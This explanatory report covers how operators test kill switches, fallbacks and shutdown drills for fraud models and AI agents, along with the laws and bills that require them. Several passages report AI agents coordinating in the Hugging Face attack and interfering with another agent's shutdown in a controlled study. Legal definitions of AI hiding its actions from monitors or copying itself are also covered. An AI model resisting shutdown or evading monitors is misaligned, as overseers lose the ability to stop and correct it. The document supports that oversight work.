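| Known-bad inputs sent through the live gate | The gate still rejects them | Bad inputs that nobody thought of | A test payment goes through, or ends up in the training data |
| Deliberate faults in the data or the model service | The trigger trips and the fallback starts | Faults that nobody thought to inject | The fault spreads to real customers |
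| Forced use of the fallback for some traffic | The fallback works, and the bank learns how well | Whether it can handle all the traffic | A little more fraud |
| Full stop drill | The whole chain works, including the people | Conditions that differ from those of the drill | An outage, or needless time on the fallback |

The bank could send each of its 20 servers a test payment every ten minutes from a card it owns. That makes 2,880 a day, or about 0.3% of traffic. Some should be known-bad inputs with a missing field, which the input gate has to catch. Others should look valid and have a known correct result. If a €9,000 test purchase that normally goes to review passed as a €90 one, the bank would learn within minutes that amounts had switched from cents to euros. Test payments should be indistinguishable from real ones until after the gate, or the bank may only be testing how its software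 treats test payments.

Engineers can test a gate or kill switch by causing faults deliberately. They call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they do it in a running production system. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random. The bank could delay the model's answers on one server, corrupt a feature file or cut off the chargeback reports, and then check that the right trigger trips. Intermittent faults are worth testing separately, because Cloudflare's engineers lost time in November 2025 when good and bad files alternated.

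In 2026, several research groups applied fault injection to language-model agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate such agents, tests them under timeouts, rate limits and changes in data formats. *MA-Mesh* (2026) terminates agents in the middle of a task and corrupts what they pass to each other. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults into the connection between agents and their tools. It bases these faults on incidents in 1,774 software repositories, which makes them more realistic than invented ones, and concludes that scale doesn't provide fault tolerance. It also labels each injected response so that people can tell a test from a real failure.

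*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for researchers to wait for them in live systems. The paper also examines silent failures and ways to protect against them. But this research is mainly about how well agents cope with faults, not whether an operator can stop the agents. The experiments on SOL, Microsoft's framework for running machine-learning programs on servers, are still unusual because they compare results with and without each safeguard.

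In a forced fallback, the bank uses the fallback rules at all times for a random 1% of cards, or 10,000 payments a day. The rules miss more fraud than the model does, which costs about 71 units a day, but using them keeps them in working order and lets the bank measure how good they are. The bank should change the 1% regularly so that the same customers don't always get the weaker protection. It also needs to switch all its traffic to the rules occasionally, because the 1% test can't show whether the fallback copes with a hundred times as many payments.

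*Full stop drills.* A ten-minute stop affects about 7,000 payments and costs roughly 49 units in extra fraud, so weekly drills would cost about 2,600 a year plus staff time. Suppose the bank needs the switch once a year because the model is declining 20% of honest customers, and a broken switch lets this continue for an extra hour, at a cost of about 158,000 units. The expected loss from a broken switch is about 34,000 units a year with yearly tests and under 1,000 with weekly tests. Weekly drills seem well worth it if they don't cause outages. The bank can reduce that risk by stopping one server first. It should also vary the time of the drills so fraudsters can't plan for ten minutes of weaker protection.

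### Practising with people and with groups of agents

Cloudflare held a large drill on 7 April 2026, after its two outages and some exercises with small teams. More than 200 staff practised using emergency access to its internal systems, which they would need if an outage disabled the security products that normally control access. Previously only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to some tools. The company has since added backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services. Automated checks keep these routes working, but Cloudflare considers drills necessary too, so that engineers can use the routes under pressure. The drill is a good model to copy, but it is weak evidence that the emergency access works, because Cloudflare's account doesn't give the number of people who got in or the time they took.

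A drill for AI agents has to check more than whether the agent appears to have stopped. Tsipursky proposes one for network operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including an account update that waits in a queue and a message to a supplier. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then independently checks that the queued actions and any delegated tasks stopped, that the credentials no longer work and that the logs recorded it all.

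An independent check matters because a system may report a stop that hasn't happened. Sanjeet (2025), in *Unexpected behavior in background responses API*, describes cancelling a language-model job on Microsoft's Azure service. A few minutes after marking the job as cancelled, the service reported it as completed and returned the full answer. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum called this a known limitation. This is one user's report, but an operator can check for the same behaviour in a drill by requesting the result again ten minutes after cancelling.

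Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for "stand-down drills" that cover agents working as a team. In these drills, an organisation orders agents to stop, then verifies that they can't access any system and aren't doing anything. The article's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing those agents one at a time could have missed this coordination. Some experimental support comes from a controlled study of 17 models, reported in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

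The example bank could run such a drill on a copy of its dispute system with simulated refunds. It might start 50 agents, let them share work and start sub-agents, and then revoke all their credentials at once. Stopping the agents one by one would be easier to set up but a worse test, because a stopped agent's tasks might pass to those still running. After revoking the credentials, the bank should monitor the refund system for at least as long as the longest scheduled job.

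### What do 30 successful drills prove?

If a switch fails with probability p each time, and the drills are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. At p = 9.5% this is 0.05. A bank with 30 clean drills can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean drills gives approximately this upper limit.

| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) |
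|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With one failure in 30, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

The earlier figure of 0.5% assumed a rate of hidden failures, which these limits make hard to confirm. A drill comes at the end of a test interval, when a fault is most likely to be present, so the average share of time the mechanism is broken is about half the failure rate in drills. To confirm 0.5% from weekly drills alone, the bank would need to show a failure rate of at most 1%, which would take 299 clean drills in a row. That is nearly six years, by which time the bank would have replaced most of the software.

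More frequent tests help, but only against the faults they can reveal. A drill that stops 20 servers tests for single-server faults 20 times but for a fault in the central service only once. The 2,880 test payments sent in a day all go through the same version of the gate, so their results are far from independent. Thirty drills on quiet Tuesday mornings are weak evidence that the switch will work on a Sunday night when the sign-in system is down. Varying the conditions is probably better than repeating an easy drill, even if more drills fail as a result.

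### What should operators measure?

Recording only whether a drill passed wastes most of what it can teach. A useful record would include these measures:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | From the start of the fault to the first alert | Staff who expect a drill watch more closely |
| Decision time | From the alert to the order to stop | People hesitate less when nothing is at stake |
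| Time to stop | From the order to the component's last action | An average hides the slowest server |
| Actions after the stop | Payments or tool calls by the stopped component | The count is also zero if the log has failed |
| Time to restore | From the order until normal service is back and the backlog is clear | The model may return before anyone has reviewed its earlier decisions |
| False trips | Trips per month with no fault behind them | A trigger that never works has none |

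OpenAI has published targets for some of these. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. Control Room then prevents further progress within 35 seconds of receiving the order, a delay caused by stored authorisations. If every step takes as long as allowed, the stop itself takes about 1% of the total time. Faster decisions would therefore help far more than OpenAI's plan to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. The September run continued for about two and a half hours, a month after OpenAI announced the 30-minute limits.

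Very few results from shutdown drills on learned systems have been published. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed any independent tests of Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without this information, outsiders have to treat the 35-second figure as the company's own claim and can't estimate how often the stop would fail.

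## What do laws and standards require?

Whether a company has to prove that it can stop its software depends on its industry. European trading firms have to test their arrangements every year, and carmakers have to demonstrate theirs before they can sell certain automated cars. Developers of the largest AI models have no such duty under US federal law, although Congress and California are considering one.

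### Trading, aircraft and cars

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", meaning that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. Its compliance staff must have either direct access to this function or constant contact with somebody who does. The regulation also requires each firm to have continuity arrangements for a failed trading system, to test them every year, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

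The US market-access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires a gate instead. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers that access. Their systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The rule doesn't mention a stop button or a fallback. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. Both the European and the American rule apply whether or not the trading software learned its behaviour from data.

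The ASTM standard F3269 describes runtime assurance for aircraft along the lines of the Simplex architecture. Its term for the untrusted part is the "complex function". Engineers need strong evidence for the rest: the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which serves as a built-in fallback. The standard is not a law and binds only manufacturers that choose it or whose regulator or customer asks for it.

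UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It binds carmakers seeking approval in countries that apply it, which include Japan and the EU members but not the United States. The driver can override the system at any time. When the car can't continue, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

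At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 361 m in those ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². The fallback must therefore drive safely for more than half a kilometre without human help. Once the car has stopped, it may not move again without manual input, a sensible restriction after what happened with the Cruise robotaxi. Carmakers must show an independent testing body that the system complies, through an audit and physical tests.

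### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

The EU AI Act places its main duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can ignore or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it requires these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate".

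Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require a backup. Before a system goes on the market, Article 9 requires tests showing that it meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider makes this assessment itself. The Act sets no maximum time for a stop and doesn't require regular drills once the system is on the market.

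The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably don't apply to the example bank's fraud model. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. If the lending department used the same fraud score to set credit limits, the exemption might no longer apply. Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, would still require the bank to plan for the model's failure. Since January 2025, it has required banks to have continuity plans for their computer systems and to test those plans at least once a year and after major changes to critical systems.

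In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards institute, has similar provisions but is voluntary. Organisations that follow it should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes don't match its intended use. They should also evaluate safety regularly and demonstrate that the system can fail safely, particularly when it is operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. That provision comes closer than Article 15 to calling for a working fallback.

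### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would create a legal duty for the largest AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The example bank would not be covered for using somebody else's model in its dispute agent.

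The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of the following outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
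- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it could include an agent that issues a few unwanted refunds.

The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't decide within five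 days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown order than it would pay in fines for defying it. The department can also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may be the stronger deterrent.

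The bill's weakest point is that it doesn't require companies to test their shutdown capability. The department verifies a shutdown only after ordering one. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Unless the department's rules require testing, a company that never tests its shutdown capability might discover a fault only in an emergency and then have 30 days to fix it. The department must also publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but these are voluntary and due 90 days after the binding rules.

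It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites as a reason for the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before anybody had disclosed the attack. The bill might not have applied because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left the controlled environment.

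On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more favourable. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches could attract supermajorities. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

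### The AI Emergency Button Act and California's proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced AI models sold in the United States, but only the companies could use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, ITPro reports. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents.

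In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to reconsider such a requirement. The order doesn't require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

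The resulting report came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals, including independent testing throughout a model's development and use, verified shutdown protocols, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut those systems down. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

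Under the California proposal, the state could act before any harm occurs if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, says officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. The House bill has no expiry date and no rule for lifting an order.

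California's recommendations are also more specific about what a stop must cover. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to work with cloud providers on procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

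None of this was law in late November. Akul Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Which rules also require a fallback?

| Rule | Status | Stop | Fallback | Proof by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
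| EU Regulation 2017/589, trading | In force | Cancel any or all open orders | Required | Continuity arrangements every year |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, trading | In force | Automatic rejection of orders over a limit | Not required | Annual review and certification |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft | Voluntary unless somebody requires it | Switch away from the complex function | Required | Verification of the trusted parts |
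| UN Regulation 157, cars | In force where countries apply it | Driver override | Required | Audit and physical tests before approval |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stop button or similar | Optional | Before sale, often by the provider itself |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Means to disengage or deactivate | Ability to fail safely | Regular evaluation |
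| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Stop output, end access, shut down | The department need only consider it | Only after an order |
| California's recommendations | Not law | Halt training, agents and access | No clear duty | Regular independent tests |

The rules for cars and aircraft require a fallback because stopping the software doesn't stop the vehicle. A trading firm also needs a fallback, because after cancelling its orders it still owns whatever it has already bought. Turning off a language model often does no harm for its developer, but a bank whose dispute agent handles 1,000 cases a day would need another way to handle them. Lawmakers seem to assume that a language model does no harm once it is off.

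The Kill Switch Act mentions moving operations to a backup or an earlier version only as a measure the department must consider. The developer of a general-purpose model can't build a substitute for every customer's process, so making the developer solely responsible for the fallback would make little sense. A law could still require the developer to keep an earlier version available where that is safe, and require customers in critical sectors to test their own fallback, as European banks already must.

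### Should the law require a kill switch?

The best argument for a legal duty is that a developer doesn't bear all the costs of waiting. Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer $5 million, while leaving a seriously faulty system running would cost it $10 million and other people $90 million. Looking only at its own losses, the developer would shut the system down when the chance of a serious fault exceeded 50%. Counting other people's losses too, it should do so when the chance exceeds 5%.

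Supporters also argue that a clear shutdown procedure is better than improvising. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A shutdown duty also restricts developers less than many alternatives do. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Lieu and Republican Brett Guthrie in favour of kill switches, though both oppose slowing AI development.

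Officials may also order shutdowns too readily, because they don't bear the losses from the disruption and may be blamed much more for acting too late than for acting too early. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns in ITPro of economic harm if somebody triggers a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who supports an emergency baseline, expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

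Paul objected to the requirement's scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's $100 million and $500 million thresholds largely settle that question for small developers, but not for a hospital whose software runs on a covered model.

A government could also misuse the power, for example by shutting down a company it dislikes or threatening to do so. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge," he says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). This removes the risk of political abuse, but the companies have the strongest financial reason to delay a shutdown. The House bill limits the risk of abuse through court review and a report to Congress, but a wrongful order could still keep a service offline for days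 before anybody reviewed it. California's narrower conditions seem better, and it would be better still if orders expired automatically after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended them.

The most difficult objection is technical. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others made a related complaint about SB 1047's "technically infeasible requirements". California's report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

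Cutting the electricity is not a reliable alternative. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Officials would first have to find the right hardware, and the data centre might keep running on on-site backup power, as data centres did in two recent events after losing their grid connection. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise existing proposals because they settle who decides on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. California's report, published about three weeks later, fills part of that gap by involving cloud providers.

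A shutdown duty can still be useful, although these limits are a reason not to promise too much. Most customers use the largest models through the developer's own service or a known cloud provider, where a stop is feasible. FOX 13 also quotes Bill Gates as saying that a kill switch is "not enough" and that companies need continuous automated monitoring, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports human-controlled switches. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring caught the problem but the automatic stop failed, so a law that required only monitoring would not have covered the failure.
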